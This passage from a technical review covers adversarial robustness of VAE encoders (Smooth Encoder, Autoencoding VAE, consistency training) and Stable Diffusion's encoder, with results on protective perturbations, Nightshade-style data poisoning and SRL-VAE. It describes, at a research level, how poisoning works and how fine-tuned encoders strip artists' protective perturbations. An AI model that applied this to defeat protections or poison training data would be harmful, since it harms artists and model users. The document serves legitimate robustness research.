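Cemgil and colleagues illustrate this with a VAE that fits into two tables. The input takes one of a finite number of values, and so does the latent. Row i of the encoder table is a bell-shaped distribution over the latent values, with its own centre μᵢ and width σᵢ. The decoder table holds a bell-shaped distribution over the inputs for each latent value. If input i occurs sᵢ times in the data, training maximises

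Σᵢ sᵢ · (VAE objective at input i),

and the objective at input i depends on row i of the encoder table but on no other row. When sᵢ is zero, μᵢ and σᵢ receive no gradient and keep the random values they had before training. The trained model fitted the data well, yet neighbouring rows of its encoder table pointed to unrelated latent values.

The decoder table was smooth, with similar distributions for neighbouring latent values. Sampling noise trains the decoder on a neighbourhood of each representation, while the encoder trains only on the exact images in the dataset. Good samples, or a smooth sequence of images from a walk through the latent space, are therefore evidence about the decoder but only weak evidence about the encoder.

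The table exaggerates the problem because each of its rows has its own parameters. A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so training on one image also changes the encoder's output at others. The example still proves that the objective does not directly constrain the encoder between training images. How badly a real encoder behaves there depends on how its architecture interpolates, and only an attack can measure that. More data would hardly help, because even with MNIST's 60,000 training images, practically none of the images within a typical attack radius of a training image are in the dataset.

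### The Smooth Encoder

To make the objective account for the neighbours of training images, the Smooth Encoder pairs each image with a neighbour and penalises the distance between their representations. One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a training image x and compute its Gaussian q(z | x).
2. Search with PGD for the image x′ within a radius ε of x whose Gaussian q(z | x′) lies furthest from q(z | x). The search needs no labels, because it attacks the representation.
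3. Sample z from q(z | x), decode it, and compute the reconstruction error for x. The decoder never has to reconstruct x′.
4. Pull both Gaussians towards the prior, and add a penalty on the distance between them.
5. Update the encoder and the decoder together.

The penalty is an entropy-regularised Wasserstein distance. Imagine drawing z from one Gaussian and z′ from the other, in pairs. There are many ways to pair them up, and the penalty is the minimum over all pairings of

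(γ/2) · E‖z − z′‖² − H,

where H is the entropy of the pairing, a measure of how spread out it is, and γ sets the strength. Without H this would be the ordinary squared Wasserstein distance, up to the factor γ/2. For Gaussians with independent dimensions the minimum has a closed form, so the PGD search accounts for nearly all the extra cost of the method. If the two Gaussians have the same fixed variances, the part that depends on x′ is just (γ/2)‖μ(x) − μ(x′)‖². Unlike a KL penalty, it does not shrink when the Gaussians widen.

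Cemgil and colleagues derive this from a model of pairs of images with linked latents, then integrate out the companion image. The result is still a lower bound on log p(x), and its gradient with respect to the decoder's parameters is the same as in a standard VAE. Simply adding perturbed images to the training set would instead teach the decoder to generate perturbed images. In practice the decoder still differs somewhat from a standard VAE's, because it receives representations from a different encoder.

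The same framework covers the β-VAE, a popular variant that multiplies the KL term by a constant β. In this case, the companions are exact copies of x. A larger β may well widen the Gaussians, which helps a little, as explained earlier, but copies of x contain no information about how the encoder maps its neighbours.

They also argue that the procedure lowers the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. If the variances are constant and PGD finds the worst neighbour, at a distance of exactly ε, the penalty is proportional to the squared ratio of output change to input change at that neighbour. Neither condition is guaranteed. The search used at most 50 steps and no restarts, and it ran only around training images, so the argument suggests that training tends to lower the constant but does not prove a bound on it.

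To check whether the search was worth the extra computation, they replaced it with a random draw from within the radius. Random companions gave limited improvements over a plain VAE, and the search was much more effective, as the linear example with one sensitive pixel would predict. Adversarial accuracy also tended to rise with longer searches, from 1 to 20 PGD steps in training, but they lacked the resources to find out where the trend stops.

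### Training an encoder on the decoder's own images

The search multiplies training time, so the same group looked for a way to avoid it. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) observe that a VAE's encoder often fails to map images from its own decoder back to the codes that produced them. When an ordinary VAE repeatedly encodes and decodes a coloured digit, the image drifts away from the original.

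The Autoencoding VAE penalises this failure directly. It encodes x and samples z, decodes z into an image x̃ = g(z), and encodes x̃ to get a second Gaussian q(z′ | x̃). The decoded image counts as a fixed input here, so the penalty sends no gradient to the decoder. The added terms in the objective amount to a penalty of

KL(q(z′ | x̃) ‖ N(ρz, (1 − ρ²)I)).

The coupling strength ρ determines how closely the second representation has to follow the first, z. At ρ = 0 it would only have to match the prior, regardless of z, and as ρ approaches 1 it has to equal z. Most of the experiments use ρ = 0.975, which gives the target distribution a standard deviation of 0.22. Missing the target by 0.22 in one dimension adds ½ to the penalty. The designer fixes this standard deviation in advance, so the encoder cannot reduce the penalty for a miss by widening its Gaussians.

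It is not obvious why this should protect against adversarial perturbations, which are not images that a decoder produces. The linear case, known as probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), shows both the reason for hope and a gap in the argument. Let the decoder be g(z) = Wz, plus pixel noise of variance v. The exact posterior distribution of z given x then has the mean

f(x) = (WᵀW + vI)⁻¹Wᵀx.

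An encoder that computes this mean is stable in two ways. First, multiplying by Wᵀ removes any part of x that the decoder cannot produce. With 784 pixels and 64 latent dimensions, there are at least 720 independent directions in which a perturbation has no effect. Second, in the other directions, if the decoder stretches by a factor s, the encoder stretches by s/(s² + v), which is never more than 1/(2√v) and is close to 1/s when the noise is small. To move the representation from one point to another, an attacker has to change the picture by about as much as the decoder's output changes between those points. So an encoder that came close to the exact posterior would be hard to attack, provided the decoder is reasonably good.

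When v goes to zero, f(g(z)) = z, and repeatedly encoding and decoding an image does not change it. If the learned encoder is off by a matrix Δ, re-encoding gives z + ΔWz instead of z, so the representation drifts. The penalty pushes ΔW towards zero.

But ΔW can be zero when Δ is not. For example, an autoencoder for two-pixel images might have a single latent number z and a decoder g(z) = (z, 0), which always leaves the second pixel black. The encoder f(x) = x₁ + kx₂ satisfies f(g(z)) = z for every k, so the penalty does not restrict k. If the second pixel varies in the training images, the reconstruction error will keep k small. If it is always black, like most corner pixels in MNIST digits, nothing restricts k, and an attacker who brightens that pixel by 0.1 moves the representation by 0.1k. A Smooth Encoder's search would find the second pixel immediately.

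The argument therefore explains why a good posterior approximation would be stable, but not why this penalty should produce one in directions that the decoder never uses. Cemgil and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee. It may work because the decoder changes throughout training. If the decoder sometimes puts a little brightness in the second pixel, re-encoding adds k times that brightness, and the penalty then acts on k. The derivation also allows pixel noise in the decoded image, which would have a similar effect, but the published pseudocode passes on the decoder's output without noise.

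A self-supervised variant updates only the encoder of an already trained VAE and keeps the decoder frozen. It draws a latent from the prior and decodes it into an image, which takes the place of x. The encoder encodes this image, the decoder reconstructs it, and the encoder encodes the reconstruction, with the same coupling between the two encodings. Because the process uses no training images, it would suit a published model whose data are private or lost. A hybrid uses both a PGD companion and a decoded one for each training image.

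### Results on coloured digits

Both papers use PGD to attack a linear classifier trained on top of a frozen encoder. They train the autoencoder without labels, keep only the mean μ(x) as the representation, and train the classifier without adversarial examples. The classifier can undo any change of scale, so an encoder cannot do better on this test just by shrinking its representations.

ColorMNIST contains MNIST digits in seven colours, the corners of the red-green-blue cube except black. One classifier predicts the digit and another predicts the colour. The results below are from *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* and are for convolutional networks. The radius is the largest change allowed in each colour value, where colour values range from 0 to 1.

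| Encoder | Digit, no attack (%) | Digit at 0.1 (%) | Digit at 0.2 (%) | Colour at 0.1 (%) | Colour at 0.2 (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Smooth Encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 21.8 | 4 |
| Smooth Encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 4 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 99.8 | 87.7 | 1.5 |
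| Hybrid, trained at 0.1 | 97.4 | 93.6 | 24.5 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 4.7 |
| Hybrid, trained at 0.2 | 97.6 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 100.0 | 83.2 | 4.7 |
| Self-supervised variant | 94.1 | 72.8 | 20.8 | 99.6 | 56.8 | 1.5 |

The colour task shows most clearly that the fault lies in the encoder. In a pure colour, each channel is either fully on or fully off, so a change of 0.1 leaves every bright value at 0.9 or more and every dark one at 0.1 or less. A simple threshold on the pixels would still identify the colour under this attack. The linear classifier gets 100% without an attack, so the VAE's representation does contain the colour, but at a radius of 0.1 the classifier's accuracy falls to 19.9%.

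The Smooth Encoder's protection stops near the radius used in training. When it is trained at 0.1, its digit accuracy is 89.6% under attacks of that radius but 1.8% at 0.2. This is expected, because the penalty only covers changes up to 0.1. Training at 0.2 solves the problem on MNIST, and also improves digit accuracy at 0.1 and without any attack. But MNIST is an easy case, because its strokes are so much brighter than the background that a change of 0.2 rarely makes a digit ambiguous. On photographs, a larger radius might force the encoder to ignore details that matter.

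The Autoencoding VAE does nearly as well at 0.1 and declines more slowly, to 54.8% at 0.2. Its training uses no attack or radius, and takes 1.5 times as long as a VAE's instead of 4 times. This is remarkable given the gap in the linear argument. But if an attacker's likely radius is known, the Smooth Encoder trained for that radius is better, by 32 percentage points at 0.2.

Combining the two penalties helps only at the small radius. The hybrid trained at 0.1 reaches 93.6% at 0.1, above either method alone, but at 0.2 it scores 24.5%, compared with 54.8% for the Autoencoding VAE without the search. The hybrid trained at 0.2 also does worse at that radius than the plain Smooth Encoder. The cause is unclear. Cemgil and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated training runs, so small differences in the table may be noise, but the drop from 54.8% to 24.5% is probably too large to be noise.

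Updating only the encoder of a trained VAE raises digit accuracy under adversarial changes of size 0.1 from 5.8% to 72.8%, so most of the original weakness does not come from the decoder or the latent's capacity. The self-supervised variant, which keeps its decoder fixed, gains less than the full method. This fits the idea that updating the decoder helps, but the variant also trains without real images, which could explain the difference equally well.

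In the Smooth Encoder paper's experiments on MNIST, architecture affected robustness less than the training objective did. Convolutional networks were somewhat more robust than fully connected ones, but the plain VAE was not robust with either.

All these figures are upper limits on robustness, since a better attack can only lower them. The original Smooth Encoder experiments used 100 PGD steps and 10 random restarts. Cemgil and colleagues noticed that weaker attacks, such as 50 steps without restarts, typically left adversarial accuracy much higher. The attacks used for the table had 40 steps and 10 restarts. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) warns that attacks on autoencoders' reconstructions often stop at weak perturbations too.

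### Results on faces

CelebA is a harder test because each photograph has labels for many attributes, and a single frozen encoder has to serve a separate classifier for each. Both papers used the same 17 attributes. In the Smooth Encoder experiments, which used a radius of 0.1 for both training and attack, the plain VAE's accuracy under attack was 0.0% on all 17. The Smooth Encoder's ranged from 0.6% for Lipstick to 86.5% for Bald. Without an attack, its accuracy was within 3 points of the VAE's on every attribute, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

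The next table gives adversarial accuracy at radius 0.1 for six of the attributes, taken from the full results in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*. The step counts are the number of PGD steps per training image.

| Attribute | VAE, no attack (%) | VAE (%) | Smooth Encoder, 5 steps (%) | Smooth Encoder, 20 steps (%) | Autoencoding VAE (%) | Self-supervised variant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
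| Bald | 97.9 | 2.1 | 71.0 | 86.5 | 83.9 | 70.0 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.4 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 33.0 | 71.7 | 56.8 |
| Blond hair | 91.5 | 0.2 | 35.9 | 53.5 | 46.4 | 37.6 |
| Wavy hair | 75.8 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 17.8 | 9.3 |
| Smiling | 87.7 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Lipstick | 84.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Training time | | 1 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

(A shorter table in the same paper puts the Autoencoding VAE at 85.2% for Bald and 3.6% for Smiling.)

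On Smiling and Lipstick, no penalty gives useful protection, and the results for Gender are similar. The best single method keeps 6.5% on Lipstick, and even the hybrid keeps only 11.2%. The high score for Bald is not representative, and it comes partly from how few of the faces are bald. All the attributes share one encoder, so these results show that an encoder's robustness depends on the task. A perturbation that moves the representation only a short distance may still push it across the boundary for Smiling if smiling and unsmiling faces lie close together.

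The comparison with the 20-step Smooth Encoder favours the Autoencoding VAE more than it should. Cemgil and colleagues copied the 20-step column from the earlier paper, which ran each attack for 100 steps, but ran their own attacks on faces for only 20. Both papers used 10 restarts, but their network architectures differed. The plain VAE scored zero on all 17 attributes in the earlier paper and up to 2.3% in the later one, which is consistent with a weaker attack. The 5-step column is a fairer comparison because the same paper trained and attacked both models. In that column, the Autoencoding VAE scores higher on 16 of the 17 attributes and ties on Smiling, and it takes less time to train.

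The Autoencoding VAE also loses some information. Without an attack, a linear classifier for Smiling gets 87.7% on the VAE's representations but 78.5% on the Autoencoding VAE's. For Gender, the figure falls from 87.6% to 82.6%. Not all the penalties have this effect, since the 5-step Smooth Encoder stays within a percentage point of the VAE on both attributes. An encoder can always become more stable by keeping less of the image, but the Autoencoding VAE lost a good part of the information about smiles and had almost no protection for the rest.

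Cemgil and colleagues examined individual attacks to see why some still succeeded. When the attack aimed to make the classifier detect a moustache, the perturbation against the VAE had no visible structure, while the one against the Smooth Encoder looked like a faint drawing of a beard. The decoder turned the Smooth Encoder's resulting representation into a man with a beard and moustache. In their exploratory checks, the reconstructions of attacked images were almost always recognisable faces. These cases are hand-picked, but they suggest that some of the attacks that still succeed add weak evidence for the attribute instead of exploiting an erratic encoder.

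The robustness also carried over to classifiers trained on few labels. For Bald and Mustache, training on a small fraction of the labelled faces gave about the same adversarial accuracy as training on all of them. This supports the idea of stabilising an encoder once, without labels, so that many users can benefit.

### A retest by another group

The DeepMind group designed both methods and the tests for them, so results from other groups are valuable. In *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues (2022) trained both models as baselines for their own method. They attacked 100 random test images in each of 10 trials, with Euclidean radii of 1, 3 and 5. The table shows the structural similarity between the original image and its reconstruction under a maximum-damage attack, where 1 means identical.

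| Model | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, 3 | MNIST, 5 | Fashion-MNIST, 1 | Fashion-MNIST, 3 | Fashion-MNIST, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Lipschitz-VAE | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Smooth Encoder | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Both penalties clearly beat the plain VAE. They also beat the Lipschitz-VAE of Barrett and colleagues, but its robustness depends heavily on the chosen Lipschitz constant, so this ranking may not hold for other settings. The Smooth Encoder does better at the smallest radius and the Autoencoding VAE at the largest, as on ColorMNIST and under latent-space attacks on Fashion-MNIST. In those latent-space attacks, as the radius grew from 1 to 5, the similarity between the reconstructions and the attacker's target rose from 0.24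 to 0.53 for the Smooth Encoder but only from 0.32 to 0.35 for the Autoencoding VAE.

The gains were smaller when Saseendran and colleagues trained a classifier on each model's representations and measured its accuracy under a latent-space attack of radius 1. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 92% to 59% for the VAE and from 94% to 69% for the Smooth Encoder, an advantage of 10 points under attack, compared with 84 on ColorMNIST. On SVHN, it fell from 62% to 26% for the VAE and from 62% to 44% for the Smooth Encoder.

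Differences between the attacks could account for much of this. A latent-space attack targets another image's representation rather than the classifier, so it leaves the plain VAE with far more correct answers than PGD would. A Euclidean limit also allows larger changes to individual pixels. A perturbation of length 1 can alter four pixels by 0.5 each, but an encoder trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel was not trained on changes that large. Researchers may also tune baselines less carefully than the method they propose. The proposed model, a deterministic autoencoder that also ties each image's representation to that of a perturbed version, kept 92% on MNIST in the same test. This supports consistency training in general, if not the Smooth Encoder.

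### Consistency under rotations and shifts

A companion image does not have to come from an attack. Sinha and Dieng (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Variational Auto-Encoders*, use changes that preserve the meaning of an image. They shift it by up to 2 pixels, rotate it by up to 15 degrees and rescale it by up to 10%, all at random. For an image x and its transformed version x′, training maximises

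(VAE objective at x) + (VAE objective at x′) − λ · KL(q(z | x′) ‖ q(z | x)).

The decoder also has to reconstruct x′, unlike in the Smooth Encoder. This makes sense here because the model should be able to generate a slightly rotated digit.

The experiments measured representation quality and fit to unseen data, both of which the penalty was meant to improve. A control VAE was trained on the transformed images without the KL penalty, to separate the penalty's effect from that of more varied data. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier reached 32.6% accuracy on the plain VAE's representations, 40.1% with transformed images, and 44.7% with the penalty as well. For NVAE, a much larger VAE, the figures were 57.9%, 66.4% and 71.4%. The penalty therefore added about 5 points in both cases.

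Other measures improved too. On MNIST, the number of latent dimensions the encoder actively used rose from 36 to 47 out of 50, which is some evidence that the penalty did not make the encoder collapse. The estimated negative log-likelihood of unseen digits (lower is better) fell from 83.7 to 81.2 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 1 it was 83.9, slightly worse than with no penalty, because the penalty had begun to outweigh the rest of the objective.

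Sinha and Dieng ran no adversarial attacks, and their results are not enough to infer how one would turn out. For example, if a vertical stroke in an MNIST digit is 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. The Euclidean length of this change is √40, or about 6.3. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 0.1 can make a change of length at most 2.8, so it cannot produce this shift, and the training transformations do not produce anything like the attack.

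The mismatch also involves direction. Shifts have two parameters, and rotation and rescaling have one each, so the changes that small transformations make to an image lie close to a four-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional pixel space. The penalty limits how far the encoder stretches these four directions but does not directly limit the other 780, where an attacker can search. For the same reason, a Smooth Encoder trained within a radius of 0.1 may still place a digit and its shifted copy far apart. Its derivation allows any rule for choosing companions, so one could train on both kinds of pair, but this was not tried in either paper.

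## Tests on the image encoders used by diffusion models

Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators with publicly downloadable weights, contains a much larger VAE than the ones in these experiments. Its encoder is also attacked in practice, because artists and photographers use software that perturbs their pictures so that it encodes them incorrectly.

### Why an image generator contains an encoder

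A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, using a network called the denoiser to predict the noise at each step. Doing this on pixels takes a lot of computation, since a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values. A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion uses a VAE encoder to compress the image to a representation of 16,384 numbers. The denoiser works only on this representation, and the decoder turns the result back into pixels.

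Generating a picture from a text prompt requires only the denoiser and the decoder. The encoder comes in when there is an input picture. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VOID*, describe two ways to imitate someone's pictures, and both begin with the encoder. In personalisation, the imitator fine-tunes the model on the representations of a few pictures until it can reproduce a face or a style. In editing, the imitator encodes one picture, adds noise to its representation z, and lets the denoiser remove the noise under a new text prompt. The starting point is

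√(1 − t)·z + √t·n,

where n is standard normal noise and t, between 0 and 1, rises with the strength of the edit. If a perturbation has shifted z, the noise hides more of the shift in a strong edit than in a mild one.

### Perturbations that protect pictures

PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze add a small perturbation to a picture before its owner publishes it, so that later edits or imitations go wrong. The cheaper of PhotoGuard's two versions solves

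minimise ‖f(x + δ) − z*‖² over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where z* is a misleading target representation and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. This is a latent-space attack with squared distance in place of the KL divergence. Mist adds a second term that raises the denoiser's error. Glaze moves an artwork's features towards those of a copy in a different style, and limits the visible change with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look.

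Nightshade poisons training data with similar perturbations. For example, it can alter a picture of a cake so that its representation resembles a car's. If a model trains on enough of these pictures with the caption "cake", it starts to produce cars when a user asks for cakes.

These tools work mainly through the encoder, even when they also target the denoiser. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) found that the largest change in the representation could be ten times the largest change in the pixels, after normalising both. Edits of protected pictures also looked much like what the decoder produced from their representations without any denoising. When the researchers perturbed the representation directly, the denoiser's predictions were still reasonable, even with a limit nearly ten times as large as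 the one for pixels. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in the encoder in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, where attacks in small experiments on personalisation lost much of their effect without the encoder's gradients. So a more stable encoder should remove most of the effect of these perturbations.

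### SRL-VAE

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, fine-tune Stable Diffusion's encoder for this purpose and call the result SRL-VAE.

1. Take a training image x. Use 10 steps of PGD to find a perturbation δ, with a change of at most 8/255 in each pixel value, that makes the reconstruction g(f(x + δ)) differ as much as possible from x. The difference is the squared error plus a multiple of LPIPS.
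2. Encode x + δ, decode it, and compute the same difference from the clean image x.
3. Compare the new encoder's output for the clean image with the original encoder's output, μ₀ and σ₀, and compute the "originality" term ‖μ(x) − μ₀(x)‖² + ‖log σ²(x) − log σ₀²(x)‖².
4. Update the encoder to reduce the difference from step 2 plus α times the originality term. The decoder stays frozen.

Training makes one pass through the 100,000 training images in 5,000 steps of 20 images each, which takes about seven hours on four graphics cards. The denoiser learned from the original encoder's representations and might not work with very different ones, so the originality term keeps the new encoder compatible with the denoiser.

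The encoder is trained so that the frozen decoder turns f(x + δ) into x. The decoder already turns the original representation of x into something close to x, so the training links the two representations indirectly. This is not quite a consistency penalty in the usual form, because no term compares f(x) with f(x + δ) directly. Freezing the decoder also prevents the encoder from simply shrinking its representations, since the decoder cannot adapt to a new scale. But the representation can still move in directions that barely change the decoder's output, and the denoiser might react to those changes.

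A more direct objective appears in work on discrete image tokenizers, encoders that replace each part of a representation with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, minimise

‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²,

summed over the parts of the representation before the codebook step, for the worst δ within the radius. Here f₀ is a frozen copy of the original encoder. Since δ = 0 is within the radius, this single term controls the representations of both clean and perturbed images.

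### Results on protected and poisoned images

Lee and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit the original and protected versions of 100 ImageNet pictures, then compared the results. PhotoGuard could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and Mist by up to 8/255, and Glaze ran at its strongest setting. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far two sets of images differ in their overall statistics, and the similarity measured with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. A low FID and a high similarity mean that the protection had little effect on the edit.

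| Protection | FID, original encoder | FID, SRL-VAE | Similarity, original encoder | Similarity, SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The gain is largest for PhotoGuard, although its perturbations were twice as large as those used in training. With SRL-VAE, the three FIDs differ by at most about 11 points, compared with 135 for the original encoder. Some of the remaining distance may have little to do with protection, because any small change to a picture can alter the edit, and FID is unreliable with only 100 images. A control with random noise of the same size would have helped separate these effects.

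In the Nightshade tests, a diffusion model was fine-tuned on 10,000 images, some of them poisoned, and then generated 100 images of the targeted concept. The tests covered four pairs of concepts, such as cake and car, in both directions. The attack counted as a success when an image's CLIP similarity to the prompt fell below 0.25. It succeeded easily against the original encoder even when few images were poisoned, but its success rate against SRL-VAE stayed low as the share of poisoned images grew. The rate also stayed low with 100 poisoned images and perturbations of up to 15/255, which are clearly visible.

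The weight α determines how much of this protection the encoder gains. The next table covers reconstructions of PhotoGuard images. PSNR measures their pixel-level accuracy in decibels, and higher is better.

| Encoder | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.7 | 0.67 | 109.5 |
| α = 0.1 | 21.8 | 0.55 | 75.9 |
| α = 0.01 | 27.2 | 0.32 | 28.5 |
| α = 0.001 | 28.4 | 0.31 | 19.9 |

Most of the gain comes from lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01. Lee and colleagues chose 0.01 because a weaker originality term lowers the quality of clean images.

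In principle, an encoder could avoid this trade-off by keeping its old output on clean images while staying stable around them, since the originality term applies only to clean images. One likely reason for the trade-off is that clean photographs also contain fine texture. If the original encoder responds strongly to certain fine patterns, matching its output on clean photographs preserves some of the sensitivity that an attacker uses. Five thousand steps may also be too few to find an encoder that both matches the old output and is stable.

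### Which encoder the perturbations targeted

These results depend on whether the perturbations targeted the original encoder or the new one. Lee and colleagues' appendix gives the formula and strength for each tool but doesn't specify the encoder. They seem to have used the same protected pictures for both encoders, and Glaze is a closed program that they could not have redirected to their own encoder. The perturbations therefore almost certainly targeted the original encoder or a similar one. If so, the tests measure whether old perturbations still work on a new encoder, not how well SRL-VAE would resist an attacker who has its weights.

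Passing such a test is still informative, because perturbations often work on related models. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, found that perturbations made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 disrupted version 2.0 almost as much. With PhotoGuard, the FID was 69.9 on version 1.5 and 67.5 on version 2.0. *VETO* (2026) reports that perturbations made for FLUX.2, a newer generator, also protect against a smaller model from the same family. SRL-VAE is closely related to the original encoder, so its fine-tuning must have removed something that the perturbations relied on.

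An encoder can learn to resist protective perturbations without adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's encoder on about 2,000 images with random Gaussian noise, training it only to give each noisy image the representation that the original encoder gives the clean one. This took about an hour. They then passed protected pictures through this encoder and the frozen decoder before editing them. Over 2,100 editing tasks, FID fell from 69.9 to 33.7 for pictures protected with PhotoGuard and from 71.8 to 33.6 for those protected with Mist. Saving the pictures as JPEG files instead reduced both to about 47. However, in the small autoencoders of Cemgil and colleagues, training with random neighbours gave only limited protection against PGD aimed at the trained encoder. Perturbations made for the original encoder are therefore probably much easier to resist than those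 aimed at the retrained one.

Lee and colleagues also plot how far the representation moves when an image changes along two random directions, and the surface is smoother for SRL-VAE. Random directions are likely to miss the direction that moves the representation most, as in the linear example with one sensitive pixel. Lee and colleagues also normalise the values before comparing the encoders, so the plots cannot show which encoder's representation moves further.

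The missing test would run PhotoGuard's objective on the new encoder and edit the resulting pictures. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did attack their fine-tuned tokenizers, using AutoAttack on the complete classifier. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a model with the original tokenizer had 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% when each pixel value could change by 4/255. With a tokenizer fine-tuned at 8/255, the figures were 89.6% and 48.8%. Fine-tuning an encoder against a frozen copy can therefore give empirical robustness. SRL-VAE may well have some too, but its published tests are not enough to tell how much.

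### Resisting poison and removing protection

An encoder that represents perturbed and clean pictures in nearly the same way cannot treat a poisoned picture differently from a protected one. This gives the company training an image generator cleaner data, but it also removes the protection for an artist who used Glaze. Lee and colleagues present both effects as robustness, although they acknowledge that PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze are meant to protect pictures.

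The experiments are stronger evidence that SRL-VAE weakens artists' existing protection than that it resists poisoning. Artists have to choose a perturbation before they publish and cannot change copies that other people have already downloaded, but anyone who wants to edit those copies can pick a new encoder later. Tests with old perturbations match this situation. They are also good evidence that SRL-VAE resists poisoned pictures already in circulation. But if a company announced that it used SRL-VAE, an attacker could make new poison for it, and the Nightshade tests do not cover that case.

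*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) explores a remedy in which the model's publisher trains the encoder to preserve the effect of protective perturbations. The publisher also trains it against simulated attempts to remove this behaviour by further fine-tuning. This is the opposite of a consistency penalty, since the encoder has to keep responding to a small change in the input. The remedy can help only if people use models trained this way.

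### Lipschitz estimates for released encoders

Qiu and colleagues report Lipschitz constants for the encoders of five released models, with separate values for the mean μ and the standard deviation σ.

| Encoder | Constant of the mean | Constant of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.67 | 5.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.88 | 12.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.63 | 6.10 |
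| SDXL | 0.86 | 3.95 |
| SDXL, EQ-VAE version | 0.87 | 3.91 |

All the constants for the mean are below 1, so Qiu and colleagues call this branch contractive and conclude that it weakens protective perturbations. The constants for the standard deviation are about eight times as large on average.

They do not explain how they estimated the constants, or in which norm. The constants cannot feasibly be computed exactly for networks of this size, and multiplying the layers' constants would almost certainly give much larger numbers. Camuto and Willetts restricted their own estimates to fully connected VAEs because of the computation required. The figures therefore probably come from ratios over sampled pairs of images, which give only a lower bound.

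Even if 0.67 were the exact Euclidean constant, an attacker could still move the mean. Suppose one number in the representation is the sum of 223 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.045. Its Euclidean constant is 0.045 × √223, or 0.67. If random noise raises or lowers each pixel value by 0.03, the changes mostly cancel, and the number typically moves by 0.02. An attacker who raises all 223 values by 0.03 moves it by 0.3, ten times the change in each pixel. That ratio would match the one Xue and colleagues measured, so their result is compatible with a contractive mean if the constant is Euclidean.

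Compression has a similar effect on the representation as a whole, because Stable Diffusion's encoder has 48 times as many inputs as outputs. With a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 0.67, the root mean square change in the representation can be up to 0.67 × √48, or about 4.6, times the root mean square change in the pixels. Whether such a change matters again depends on how far apart the representations of different pictures are.

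*VOID*'s own experiments suggest that attacks on the mean still work. With the same limit of 8/255 per pixel value, the average FID over six imitation methods and five datasets was 13.9 for random noise, 93.9 for Glaze and 95.5 for Nightshade. Qiu and colleagues describe both tools as attacks that steer the encoder towards a misleading representation, and report an average similarity of about 0.65 between the representations of protected and original pictures. If this is the cosine similarity they use elsewhere, it corresponds to a turn of about 49 degrees, which is large for a perturbation that is supposed to be hard to see, even if much of the original picture survives.

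The standard deviation σ is also a weakness. The main part of VOID's perturbation maximises the sum of σ over all dimensions, so that the sample μ + σ·n is mostly noise. With this part alone, the average FID was 366, far above the 113 of the best earlier method in the main comparison. An editor could try to avoid the noise by using μ without sampling, but Qiu and colleagues do not report testing this. They fine-tuned the encoder, decoder and denoiser together on protected pictures, with an extra penalty to bring σ back towards normal values, but the edits were still badly blurred.

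This matters for SRL-VAE because its originality term controls σ only on clean images. If training decodes a random sample, a large σ on a perturbed image spoils the reconstruction, so the loss discourages it. If training decodes only the mean, nothing in the objective limits σ on perturbed images, and an attack of this kind could succeed even if the encoder's mean were perfectly stable.

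## Tests on large pretrained image and text encoders

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' objective for image tokenizers compares an encoder with a frozen copy of itself. Work on CLIP had used the same objective two years earlier. CLIP, which supplied the similarity scores in the tests of SRL-VAE, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that share one space. Its developers trained it on about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, raising the cosine similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowering it for the other captions in the batch.

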